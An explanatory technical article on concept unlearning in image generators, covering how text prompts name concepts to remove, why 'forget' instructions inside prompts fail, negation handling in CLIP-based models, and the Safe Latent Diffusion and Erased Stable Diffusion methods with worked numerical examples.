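# Using text prompts to specify what an image generator should unlearn

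## Prompts, image generators and the removal of concepts

Concept unlearning, also known as concept erasure, alters a trained image generator so that it stops producing a visual concept but keeps its other abilities. The concept can be anything visual that a person can name, such as an object, an attribute like purple hair, a facial expression, a particular person's face, a painter's style, or a combination of these. The motives are mostly legal and safety-related, since generators train on very large collections of pictures and learn to produce nudity, artists' styles and the faces of real people. Altering an existing generator costs far less than training a new one without the unwanted material.

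Often the developer describes the concept to be removed with only a phrase. In *Prompting Forgetting*, Nagasubramaniam, Karamchandani and colleagues (2025) presented Text-to-Unlearn, which removes features from a face generator given only a text such as "purple hair", "angry" or "curly long hair". Such a text is a target prompt, as distinct from a user prompt, which someone later types to get a picture. How a target prompt can change a generator depends on whether the generator takes text as input.

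### Two ways of making an image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained such a generator by setting it against a second network. The generator G makes a picture from random numbers z. The discriminator D receives a picture x and returns the probability that it came from the training collection and not from G. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

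$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator, D, is trained to give high values to real pictures and low values to generated ones, while the generator, G, is trained to make D get this wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues compared D to police and G to counterfeiters. In the ideal case, the fakes become so good that D returns 1/2 for every picture.

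The random list z is the latent code, and after training it works roughly like an address for a picture. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a face generator whose latent code has 512 numbers. A small network converts z into a second code of the same length, w, which then adjusts each of the 18 layers that build the picture. Karras and colleagues mixed the codes of two faces to see what each layer controls. Copying the settings of the coarsest layers from one face to another transferred the pose, general hairstyle, face shape and glasses. The finest layers transferred mainly the colour scheme.

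This design takes no text input, so a developer who wants to remove "purple hair" must first find out which codes produce it. The codes also don't separate features cleanly. Karras and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains no long-haired men. The mapping from z to pictures then has to curve around the missing combination, so changing the codes to lengthen the hair may also change the sex of the face. The second code, w, removes much of this curvature but not all of it. Nagasubramaniam and colleagues list this entanglement among the main difficulties of unlearning in GANs, since an edit aimed at one feature easily changes others.

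A diffusion model works in many steps, and most diffusion models that make pictures on request do take text. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, developed the design behind Stable Diffusion, an open model on which much of the research on concept removal still runs. During training, an encoder compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the procedure adds random noise to the grid, and a network learns to predict that noise. The penalty is the squared error

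$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2,$$

where ε is the noise added, z_t the noisy grid at step t, and τ(y) the encoded caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time (50 steps is a common setting), after which a decoder expands the clean grid into an image. Researchers call the compressed grid "latent" too, but it is the picture itself in compact form, whereas a GAN's latent code is the input from which the picture comes.

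The caption enters through a text encoder and a mechanism called cross-attention. The encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. At every step, each location in the emerging picture supplies a "query" vector, and each word supplies a "key" and a "value". The layer compares queries with keys and computes

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV.$$

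The entry M_ij is the weight of word j at location i, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each location receives a mixture of the words' values, weighted by how well its content matches each word, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also explains. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) plots these weights for a picture of a bear and a bird, and shows that the word "bear" has the most weight at the bear's pixels.

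So a phrase has an identifiable route into a diffusion model, and a method for removing a concept can intervene along it. But a word can change more than the attribute it describes. Hertz and colleagues point out that adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape too.

### Comparing a phrase with a picture

A GAN has no such route. Both kinds of generator need a way to judge whether a picture shows what a phrase describes, and the usual tool is CLIP, introduced by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for texts, that encode their inputs as vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For a batch of N pairs, training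 raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, which number over a billion at this batch size.

The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. If all vectors have length 1, as they do in CLIP after normalization, the cosine equals the dot product, a point that the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) makes in its account of CLIP. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a photograph of a woman with purple hair has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and that three texts have these (invented) ones:

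- "purple hair": (0.6, 0.8), so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- "blonde hair": (0.96, −0.28), so the similarity is 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60
- "a parachute": (−0.6, 0.8), so the similarity is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0

The photograph lies closest to "purple hair". It also lies fairly close to "blonde hair", because both texts describe hair. Even an unrelated text often scores above zero, as Nagasubramaniam and colleagues note, so a CLIP similarity means little until one compares it with others.

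CLIP also condenses a whole text into one vector, so "curly long hair" becomes a single point in the space, with no separate entries for "curly" and "long". CLIP is used inside generators as well as alongside them. Stable Diffusion v1.4, for example, processes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) still used this generator in October 2026.

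### Removal and preservation

Unlearning makes two demands on a generator, and meeting either alone is easy. A broken model produces no purple hair, and an untouched model preserves everything. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, wrote the pair in set notation. Let M(p) be the images that the original model makes from an input p, and M_u(p) those of the altered model. Then

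- for every target input t, M_u(t) ∩ M(t) = ∅ (removal);
- for every other input p, M_u(p) ⊆ M(p) (preservation), which in practice they relax to "similar enough".

Read literally, this is too weak, because a model that outputs a black square for every target prompt satisfies both lines. Liu and colleagues regard such an output as trivial and want the model to keep the rest of the picture when it removes a concept. The prompt "a naked girl playing on a beach" should yield a clothed girl playing on a beach, and a model that has unlearned "white dog" should draw the same dog doing the same thing in another colour. They concede that how far forgetting should extend is partly a matter of opinion.

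A method therefore needs some idea of what to put in the concept's place. The objective in *SELECT* (2025), a paper on how far an erasure should reach, makes this explicit with an anchor, the text or image that stands in for the target:

$$\min_\Delta \; D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),\, f_W(C_r)\big)$$

W is the original weights, Δ the change to them, f the model's behaviour and D a measure of difference. The first term makes the altered model respond to the target c_t as the original responded to the anchor a. The second keeps its behaviour on the remaining concepts C_r the same, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

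Whether an erasure goes too far depends on which concepts count as remaining. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) defines an erase set, which holds the target and everything that falls under it, and a preserve set, which holds all other concepts. If the target is "car", "red car" belongs to the erase set and "bus" to the preserve set. The boundary is harder to draw when a harmless concept nearly always appears with the target. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) automatically collects such concepts, which an erasure should leave intact, from images of the target: "person" and "woman" for nudity, "stars" and "moon" for Van Gogh, and "freshwater" and "fins" for the tench, a fish.

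Filtering is an older remedy that is easy to confuse with unlearning. A filter inspects finished pictures and blocks the bad ones, but leaves the generator's capabilities unchanged. Filters are cheap and quick to adjust, but Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that they misclassify pictures and that users get around them easily. Once a company has published a model's weights, it also can't control whether anyone runs the filter.

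Deleting training data is a different problem from removing a concept. "Machine unlearning" originally meant making a model behave as if it had never seen certain records, for instance because a person had invoked the right to be forgotten. This does not guarantee that the model loses an ability. In an example from Nie and colleagues, a model that has unlearned Superman may still draw someone very like him when a prompt asks for a man in blue tights and a red cape, because it can combine parts it learned elsewhere. A generator may also stop drawing a concept while its weights still contain traces of the pictures it learned from.

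Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and steer each generation away from the concept. Dai and colleagues, whose own method is of this kind, find this approach appealing for deployment because one unchanged model can serve many different removal requests. The drawback is that the method must detect from each user prompt whether the concept is present. If the target is "mammal", a similarity-based method can miss "a poodle running in the park" because the prompt doesn't contain the word "mammal". Such steering is not unlearning in the strict sense, because the generator can still produce the concept once the steering is off.

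### What the text is for

In unlearning, text can name what to remove, supply the training signal that changes the model's weights, and score the result. A method may use text for one of these purposes and not the others. Nagasubramaniam and colleagues describe earlier work in which Moon and colleagues removed features such as bangs from GANs. That method used a word to name the feature but a curated set of images for training. Text-to-Unlearn needs no such set and uses CLIP to derive its training signal from the prompt.

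Nagasubramaniam and colleagues also use the prompt for scoring. They show a picture to a model that answers questions about images and ask it "Does this figure show {text}? Please answer yes or no", with the target prompt in place of {text}. The score, called VQAScore, is the probability that the model answers "yes".

A phrase that is clear to a human reader can be a poor training signal if CLIP doesn't represent it well, and a poor way to measure whether unlearning worked. Liu and colleagues tested CLIP as a measure by having it choose between a target text and an alternative. On real photographs it was right every time for churches and parachutes, but only about 66% of the time for nudity and for Van Gogh's style. Single-purpose detectors were not reliably better. In the same study, NudeNet, a common nudity detector, missed about half of the real nude images. A low score after unlearning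 may therefore mean either that the concept is gone or that the model used to measure it fails to detect it.

### Three readings of "curly long hair"

A target prompt that names two properties is ambiguous about what to remove, even with a perfect training signal and a perfect judge. For example, if faces have hair that is either curly or straight and either long or short, there are four kinds of face, and the prompt "curly long hair" has at least three readings.

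| Kind of face | Remove only faces with both properties | Remove every face with either property | Remove what the model associates with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curly and long | removed | removed | removed |
| Curly and short | survives | removed | depends on the model |
| Straight and long | survives | removed | depends on the model |
| Straight and short | survives | survives | should survive, but may change |

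In ordinary English, adjectives narrow a noun, which favours the reading in which both properties must be present. Nie and colleagues formalize this reading. They define a combination as a conjunction, c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ c_k, and require a method to erase the whole while keeping each part. On the other reading, either property suffices, and the prompt is a list of unwanted features. This sounds forced for hair, but Nagasubramaniam and colleagues present their multi-attribute prompts as a way to unlearn "multiple undesired features" with a single text, which fits a list at least as well as a conjunction. Their formal goal, that the generator should no longer produce the feature or concept "described by" the prompt, is compatible with both readings.

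A developer may get removal by association without asking for it, because models associate phrases with things the phrases do not mention. In one test in *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a diffusion model from which Van Gogh's style had supposedly been removed still produced it when the prompt asked for a starry night. With hair, the outcome depends on how similar each kind of face is to the phrase, as measured by the model. Suppose the similarities are 0.30 for curly and long, 0.26 for curly and short, 0.23 for straight and long, and 0.17 for straight and short (again invented numbers). If the training in effect suppresses everything above 0.28, only long curly hair disappears, as under the conjunction. If it suppresses everything above 0.20, only short straight hair is left, as under the list. If the threshold is 0.25, all curly hair disappears and long straight hair stays, which matches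 neither of the other readings. The effect may also extend beyond hair. If long hair and female faces often appeared together in the data, the altered generator might produce fewer women.

The readings also differ in what should replace a removed face. Under the conjunction, straightening long curls or cutting them short is enough, and changing only one property leaves more of the original picture intact. Under the list, both properties must change because only short straight hair is still allowed. All three readings remove long curls, however, so a drop in the score for "curly long hair" is consistent with any of them. A test would have to check what happened to the other three kinds of face to distinguish the readings.

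## Asking the model to forget inside the user prompt

The easiest way to use a target prompt would be to include it in the user prompt, with a request to leave the concept out. Such instructions can change how language models behave, so it was natural to try them on image generators. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the sentence "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" before a request for a picture of him. The diffusion models still produced pictures of him, or pictures with his brush strokes and colours.

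This prompt includes a request for what it has just ruled out, and a human illustrator might well draw Van Gogh too. A second prompt avoids the contradiction because its only instruction to SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, is to produce an image that does not rely on any information, style or visual attributes associated with Van Gogh. The images still showed the target, as they did in the same test with Mickey Mouse. These are only a few examples with no failure rate, but they make it unlikely that the contradiction alone explains the result.

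### What the instruction changes

Zhang and colleagues then looked for an effect of the instruction at each stage between the prompt and the picture. The first stage is the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5. If the instruction worked there, the embedding of the whole prompt should move away from that of a plain phrase such as "a photo of Vincent van Gogh":

$$\cos(E(p_{\text{unlearn}}), E(p_c)) < \cos(E(p_{\text{base}}), E(p_c))$$

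E is the text encoder, p_c the plain phrase, and p_base the request without the instruction. Across ten concepts the similarity fell by 0.045 on average, so the embeddings technically pass this test. But any rewording changes an embedding a little, and a control prompt that repeated the concept with no instruction to forget ended up about as similar to the plain phrase as the unlearning prompt did. Deleting the concept's name from the unlearning prompt lowered the similarity by 0.241, while deleting words such as "forget" and "anything" changed it by only 0.027. The embedding depends mostly on which concept the prompt names, and hardly at all on the instruction to forget it.

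Zhang and colleagues generated eight images per concept and prompt type and measured their CLIP similarity to the plain phrase. The instruction to forget lowered the similarity by about 0.0006 on average, and it fell for only six of the ten concepts. Prompts with an ordinary negation did no better.

The image result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is also measured with CLIP. In Liu and colleagues' tests, CLIP often missed Van Gogh's style even in real pictures. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, found a similar weakness when they compared pictures made from matching positive and negated prompts. For OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, scores from CLIP alone differed by at most 0.008 between the two, while scores from a combination of CLIP, a question-answering model and an object detector differed by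 0.093. CLIP similarity can therefore stay almost the same even when a concept has been partly suppressed, so Zhang and colleagues' argument has to rest partly on their example pictures, where the concept is plainly visible.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues measured cross-attention by adding up the attention weights on the concept's words and averaging the total over all locations and denoising steps. The instruction lowered this average by about 0.004. Even that small drop may not reflect suppression, because the weights at each location sum to one and any added words take a share. The instruction words did receive noticeable attention, so the model had not simply skipped them.

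### Why "forget" does not subtract

The cross-attention formula helps to explain the failure. Each location receives a weighted sum of the words' values, and the softmax makes every weight positive. If a prompt contains "forget" and "Gogh", both words are therefore added to the sum. "Forget" can take some weight away from "Gogh", but it can't make that weight negative, so the formula can't subtract "Gogh". For the instruction to work, the encoder would have to give "Gogh" a quite different vector when "forget" comes before it, or the denoising network would have to learn that the two vectors together mean the concept should be absent. The architecture allows either, but training does little to encourage them. The model learns to predict noise from captions, and captions mostly mention things that are in the picture, so it learns to add the concepts a prompt mentions.

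Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found that captions rarely say what a picture lacks. Only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, some 400 million image-text pairs widely used to train public CLIP models, contain a negation. Many of those negations are unrelated to what is missing from the picture. For example, the caption for a photograph of ribs includes "you will NOT fail with this technique".

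The same study tested CLIP on photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as glasses. For each photograph, CLIP had to choose between a text that affirmed the attribute and one that denied it. It was right 60.8% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With prompts of the same format, CLIP sorts pictures into a thousand categories with 73.4% accuracy, so it recognizes what a picture shows much better than it tells an affirming text from a denying one.

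*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP could pick the right description of a photograph from four. On one dataset, CLIP was correct 82% of the time when the right answer stated what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was missing. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time, so the low score points to a systematic error. CLIP-type models often chose a sentence saying that a clearly visible object was absent, presumably because the sentence named the object. Larger encoders, with up to 632 million parameters, and newer designs did no better.

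CLIP retains some information about negation. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of the text encoder that process it, and Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found a direction in the embedding space associated with it. But they had to intervene and steer the embeddings along that direction to make CLIP handle negation correctly. This fits the small shift in the text test, where the instruction affected the embedding too weakly to change what it represents.

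Training the text encoder can partly fix this. Park and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on 229,000 image-text pairs, with captions that correctly stated what a picture lacked, and used it in Stable Diffusion v1.4. On 107 prompts with negations, the share of pictures that showed the subject and left out the excluded thing rose from 0.295 to 0.449, but more than half of the pictures still failed.

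The new encoder helped much less on *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test whose prompts exclude properties and relations but keep the objects, as in "a non-red cup". It raised Stable Diffusion v1.5's score from 14.5% to 14.9%, though the two runs used different guidance settings, so this isn't a clean comparison. Even without negation, v1.5 satisfied only 36% of prompts with a single positive statement. Still, an encoder that represents "not red" correctly is of little use if the denoising network cannot act on it.

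### Exclusion requests to newer generators

Zhang and colleagues restrict their conclusion to generators with CLIP-style text encoders, and they tested few concepts and models. Newer systems often use a large language model to read the prompt or rewrite it first. Whether they follow instructions to leave something out depends on the system and the kind of request.

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, gave eight generators prompts such as "a bath room with sinks and mirrors, no horse anywhere in the scene". They also collected prompts that people had written for their own purposes and that contained negations. The table gives the share of images that showed what the prompt had excluded.

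| Generator | Template prompts | Real user prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 (proprietary) | 2% | 28% |
| Ideogram v3 (proprietary) | 8% | 55% |
| Nano Banana (proprietary) | 12% | 38% |
| SD3.5-Medium (open) | 34% | 69% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open) | 43% | 70% |
| OmniGen2 (open) | 51% | 67% |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 64% | 72% |
| SD3.5-Large (open) | 64% | 70% |

The proprietary systems have nearly solved the simple case, which is surprising given the older Stable Diffusion results. They do much worse on prompts from real users, although that column covers only 62 prompts with one image each. Including a language model in the pipeline does not guarantee good results, since Qwen-Image uses one to encode prompts and is among the worst in the table.

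Huang and colleagues also measured attention inside three of the open generators when a prompt named something that should not appear in the picture, for example in a negation or a figure of speech. The word for that thing received 83% to 90% of the attention it got when the prompt requested the thing. Cue words such as "no" and "like" received less attention than ordinary words. The pattern in Stable Diffusion therefore also appears in models with other architectures and encoders.

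Part of the proprietary generators' advantage may come from prompt rewriting. When the researchers ran prompts through Ideogram's rewriter before giving them to the open generators, failures on negated prompts fell to 11% or less. That rewriter tends to drop the unwanted word. Qwen-Image's rewriter tends to keep the word and state that the thing is absent, and on these prompts it raised Qwen-Image's own failure rate from 64% to 81%. Google's *Gemini image generation best practices* advises users to describe "an empty, deserted street" instead of asking for "no cars". All this agrees with the deletion test on CLIP, where only removing the concept's name made a large difference.

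Excluding a property is often harder than excluding an object. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven open generator configurations and found that accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% when the prompt requested a colour to 31.3% when it ruled one out. In 41.5% of all failed requirements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt forbade. This matters for targets like "purple hair", where the generator should remove the colour but keep the hair.

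Gautam and colleagues included exclusions of both kinds, some implicit, like "unlit lamp". Human judges saw the excluded target in 87.3% of the pictures that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, two recent open models, made from negated prompts. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 suppressed targets about 3.5 times as strongly as the open models did, but scored only 0.093 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That low score seems inconsistent with the 2% failure rate in the table. The harder prompts explain part of the gap, and so does the automatic scoring, which recognized far fewer successes than the human judges did. GPT-Image-1.5 still did much better than the open models in both studies.

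Concepts that usually occur together are a further difficulty. Diffusion models tend to put bread in "a bakery without bread", as Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Negation without Confusion*, but can leave it out of an ordinary room. The word "bakery" brings bread with it even if the model handles "without" correctly. Their remedy takes the removal out of the sentence. A language model writes one set of texts full of bread and another set that describes a bakery with none, and the method extracts the main direction of each set in the embedding space. It then replaces the prompt's embedding x with

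$$\hat{x} = (I - P_B)P_S\,x + P_S(I - P_B)\,x,$$

where P_S keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the breadless-bakery direction, and I − P_B deletes the part that lies along the bread direction. If the bread direction were (1, 0), for instance, I − P_B would turn (0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6). On FLUX.1 this raised the average score for respecting negations from 0.661 to 0.842, and on Stable Diffusion v1.5 from 0.460 to 0.595. *SpaceVLM* (2025) also removes the excluded concept from the text embedding explicitly, and improved accuracy on negated prompts by up to 37% in a GAN that takes text through CLIP.

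### Why the target prompt needs its own procedure

In both of these methods, the text specifies which concept to remove, and a separate calculation removes it. The concept's name dominates the embedding, so "forget Van Gogh" fails as an instruction, but "Van Gogh" is an effective pointer to what the model associates with him. Negative guidance, for example, computes what a text would add to the picture and pushes the denoising away from it. Huang and colleagues note that methods which suppress a given word need that word to be specified first, and that users don't specify it. A developer who supplies a target prompt has already done so.

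A generator that follows every instruction to exclude a concept still hasn't unlearned it. The instruction affects only the prompt that contains it, so a user who wants the concept can leave it out. Adding the instruction to every request automatically would only steer the output. The generator can reliably avoid the concept whatever the user types only if the target prompt is used to change the model's weights before the user enters a prompt.

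## Safe Latent Diffusion and Erased Stable Diffusion: a list of harms and a short phrase

Removing a concept by naming it goes back to two methods for Stable Diffusion. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) steered every generation away from a single text that lists twenty kinds of harm. Four months later, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains this kind of steering into the weights, usually with a target prompt of a word or two.

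### Guidance towards a text and away from it

Both methods build on a calculation that diffusion models already perform in order to follow a prompt. Developers leave out the caption for some of the training examples, so the network learns to predict noise both with a text and without one. At each step of generation, the model makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

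In this formula for classifier-free guidance, p is the user prompt, ε(z_t) is the prediction without text, and α is the guidance scale, often 7.5. The bracketed term is what the text adds to the prediction.

Suppose, again in two dimensions, that the network predicts (0.2, 0.5) without text and (0.6, 0.4) for "nudity". The difference is (0.4, −0.1). Ordinary guidance at α = 7.5 adds 7.5 times this difference to the prediction without text, which gives (3.2, −0.25). Negative guidance subtracts the difference instead. With a strength of 1, it gives (0.2, 0.5) − (0.4, −0.1) = (−0.2, 0.6).

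The simplest form is the negative prompt, which was already in common use. It replaces the no-text prediction with the prediction for an unwanted text n, so the model computes ε(n) + α[ε(p) − ε(n)]. This fails when the user's prompt p asks for exactly what n rules out, because the two predictions are then nearly equal, the bracketed term is almost zero, and the result is close to the prediction for the unwanted text. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested negative prompts on FLUX.1-dev with short user prompts that named an object. A classifier still recognized the object in 82.9% of the images, compared with 88.3% without a negative prompt.

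### A list of twenty harms

Safe Latent Diffusion keeps the prediction made without text and adds a third prediction, for the target prompt S. Schramowski and colleagues based S, a comma-separated list, on the content policies of commercial generators such as DALL-E. Half of its items concern violence and abuse: hate, harassment, humiliation, violence, brutality, cruelty, suffering, harm, weapons and child abuse. The others are suicide, sexual content, nudity, obscene gestures, blood, bodily fluids, illegal activity, theft, vandalism and drug use. A developer can add or delete items by editing the text.

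The method subtracts a safety term γ inside the guidance formula:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,[\epsilon(z_t,S) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

The factor μ decides, separately for each number in the prediction, whether to correct it and by how much:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\; s\,|\epsilon(z_t,p)-\epsilon(z_t,S)|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon(z_t,p)-\epsilon(z_t,S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

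The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the explanation beside it describes a factor capped at 1. The threshold λ determines which numbers count as moving the image towards the listed harms, and the scale s sets how quickly the correction reaches full strength.

Suppose S gives (0.6, 0.4), the user prompt gives (0.5, 0.7), and the prediction without text is again (0.2, 0.5). Let λ be 0.01 and s be 1000. For the first number, 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 is below the threshold λ, so the method subtracts the full 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 that the list adds there. For the second, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 is above λ, so the method leaves the user prompt's guidance unchanged. The bracket goes from (0.3, 0.2) to (−0.1, 0.2).

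Schramowski and colleagues offer four preset strengths. Weak uses s = 200 and λ = 0 and begins corrections after 15 steps, so the overall composition can form first. Max uses s = 5000 and λ = 1 and begins corrections immediately. All but the weakest have a momentum term, which strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. For prompts that would otherwise produce nudity, Medium tends to add a bikini, while the stronger settings add more clothing, such as a dress.

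To test the method, the researchers collected 4,703 user-written Stable Diffusion prompts that were likely to produce offensive images. The collection, I2P, is now a standard benchmark. An automatic detector rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for bad words would miss nearly all of them. But two image classifiers flagged 39% of Stable Diffusion's pictures as inappropriate. That share fell to 19% with the Medium setting and 9% with Max, while using the same list as a negative prompt gave 18%. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers also flag harmless pictures at a rate of roughly 9%, so the true share under Max may be much smaller.

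The correction also works when the user prompt doesn't mention the harm. Stable Diffusion made nude images for more than 75% of requests for a "japanese body", compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. Safe Latent Diffusion's Strong setting reduced the figure for Japan to 12%.

This approach works only if the generator has learned what the listed words look like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing every offensive image from the training data. They also warn that someone could reverse the sign of the correction to make the generator produce mostly inappropriate images.

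### Training the guidance into the weights

With ESD there is no correction to switch off or reverse, because the change is in the weights. Gandikota and colleagues begin with the distribution they would like the altered model to have. An image x should become less likely the more it looks like the concept c:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

P is the original model's distribution, and η sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c)P(c)/P(x). Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x removes P(c), which doesn't depend on the image:

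$$\nabla\log P_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla\log P(x) - \eta\,[\nabla\log P(x \mid c) - \nabla\log P(x)]$$

In a diffusion model, the predicted noise is proportional to such a gradient, taken for noisy images. The factor is the same for every term, so noise predictions can replace the gradients:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)]$$

ESD's formula is classifier-free guidance with −η in place of α. Safe Latent Diffusion performs a similar subtraction each time it generates an image, while ESD uses the result as a training target.

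Training needs two copies of the model, one frozen and one that changes. For the target prompt "nudity", each step works as follows:

1. The changing copy starts from random noise and partly denoises it with "nudity" as its prompt.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in the result twice, with the word and without it.
3. The formula combines these two predictions into the target.
4. The procedure adjusts the changing copy so that its own prediction for "nudity" moves towards the target.

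In the earlier example, the frozen copy predicts (0.2, 0.5) without text and (0.6, 0.4) with it, so the target at η = 1 is (−0.2, 0.6). The changing copy still predicts (0.6, 0.4) at first, an error of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which training reduces. At η = 3 the target would be (−1.0, 0.8), much further from the prediction with text. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 such training steps. They need no photographs because the model generates its own examples from the target prompt.

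When a user later types "nudity", the model applies guidance as usual but with the new prediction, so guidance strengthens the avoidance of nudity instead of the prompt. If the prediction without text has stayed the same, the result is (0.2, 0.5) + 7.5 × (−0.4, 0.1) = (−2.8, 1.25), whereas the original model gave (3.2, −0.25).

The choice of weights to train determines how closely the removal is tied to the word. Cross-attention layers take the prompt as input, so changing only these mainly affects prompts that name the concept. The other layers help draw a car even when the prompt doesn't contain the word "car". Gandikota and colleagues therefore tune cross-attention for artists' styles (ESD-x) and the remaining layers for nudity and objects (ESD-u). Using ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style also weakened other artists' styles somewhat. ESD-x removed less nudity than ESD-u because many I2P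 prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it.

### What a short phrase removed

Erased Stable Diffusion's best results are for removing artistic styles. Thirteen participants saw five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made another picture. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar artist (3.16). After ESD-x removed the artist's name, the score fell to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for a negative prompt. Imitations of artists that ESD-x had not removed still scored 2.92, so the damage to other styles was small.

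Objects were harder to remove. Gandikota and colleagues made ten altered models, each without one class of object. On average, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the removed object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but the share for the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. "French horn" disappeared almost completely (from 99.6% to 0.4%), but the other classes dropped to 49.4%. "Church" fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. In some pictures, ESD had removed only the crosses from churches or the ribs from parachutes, so the phrase had targeted a typical detail instead of the whole object.

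For nudity, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's I2P images and in 134 after ESD-u, a reduction of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data, still produced 417 such images. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, but accuracy on unrelated objects then fell by 34% instead of 7%. *Obliviate* (2026) reports that a larger η also generally erased more but made the pictures worse in generators that produce an image piece by piece, as a language model writes text.

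Gandikota and colleagues also trained ESD on the whole list from Safe Latent Diffusion. The table gives the share of I2P images that classifiers flagged in each category, with η = 1 in both ESD columns.

| Category | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | ESD, "nudity" | ESD, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 20% | 9% | 25% | 17% |
| Harassment | 34% | 17% | 9% | 16% | 16% |
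| Violence | 43% | 23% | 14% | 37% | 24% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 7% | 32% | 22% |
| Sexual | 35% | 14% | 6% | 16% | 17% |
| Shocking | 52% | 30% | 13% | 41% | 16% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 6% | 29% | 22% |

Targeting the single word "nudity" mainly reduced sexual content, as expected, but it also halved harassment content. Targeting the full list removed much more violent and shocking content and almost as much sexual content. One target prompt can therefore combine twenty items without an obvious loss, at least when they all belong to the broad theme of offensive images.

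The erasure prompt does not have to name a concept exactly, but its wording still matters. In another test, Gandikota and colleagues tried to erase the Eiffel Tower using five paraphrases, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then asked for it by name. The tower appeared in 38 of 100 images on average, down from 79. They conclude that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase and not just its words, though the tower still appeared nearly half as often as before.

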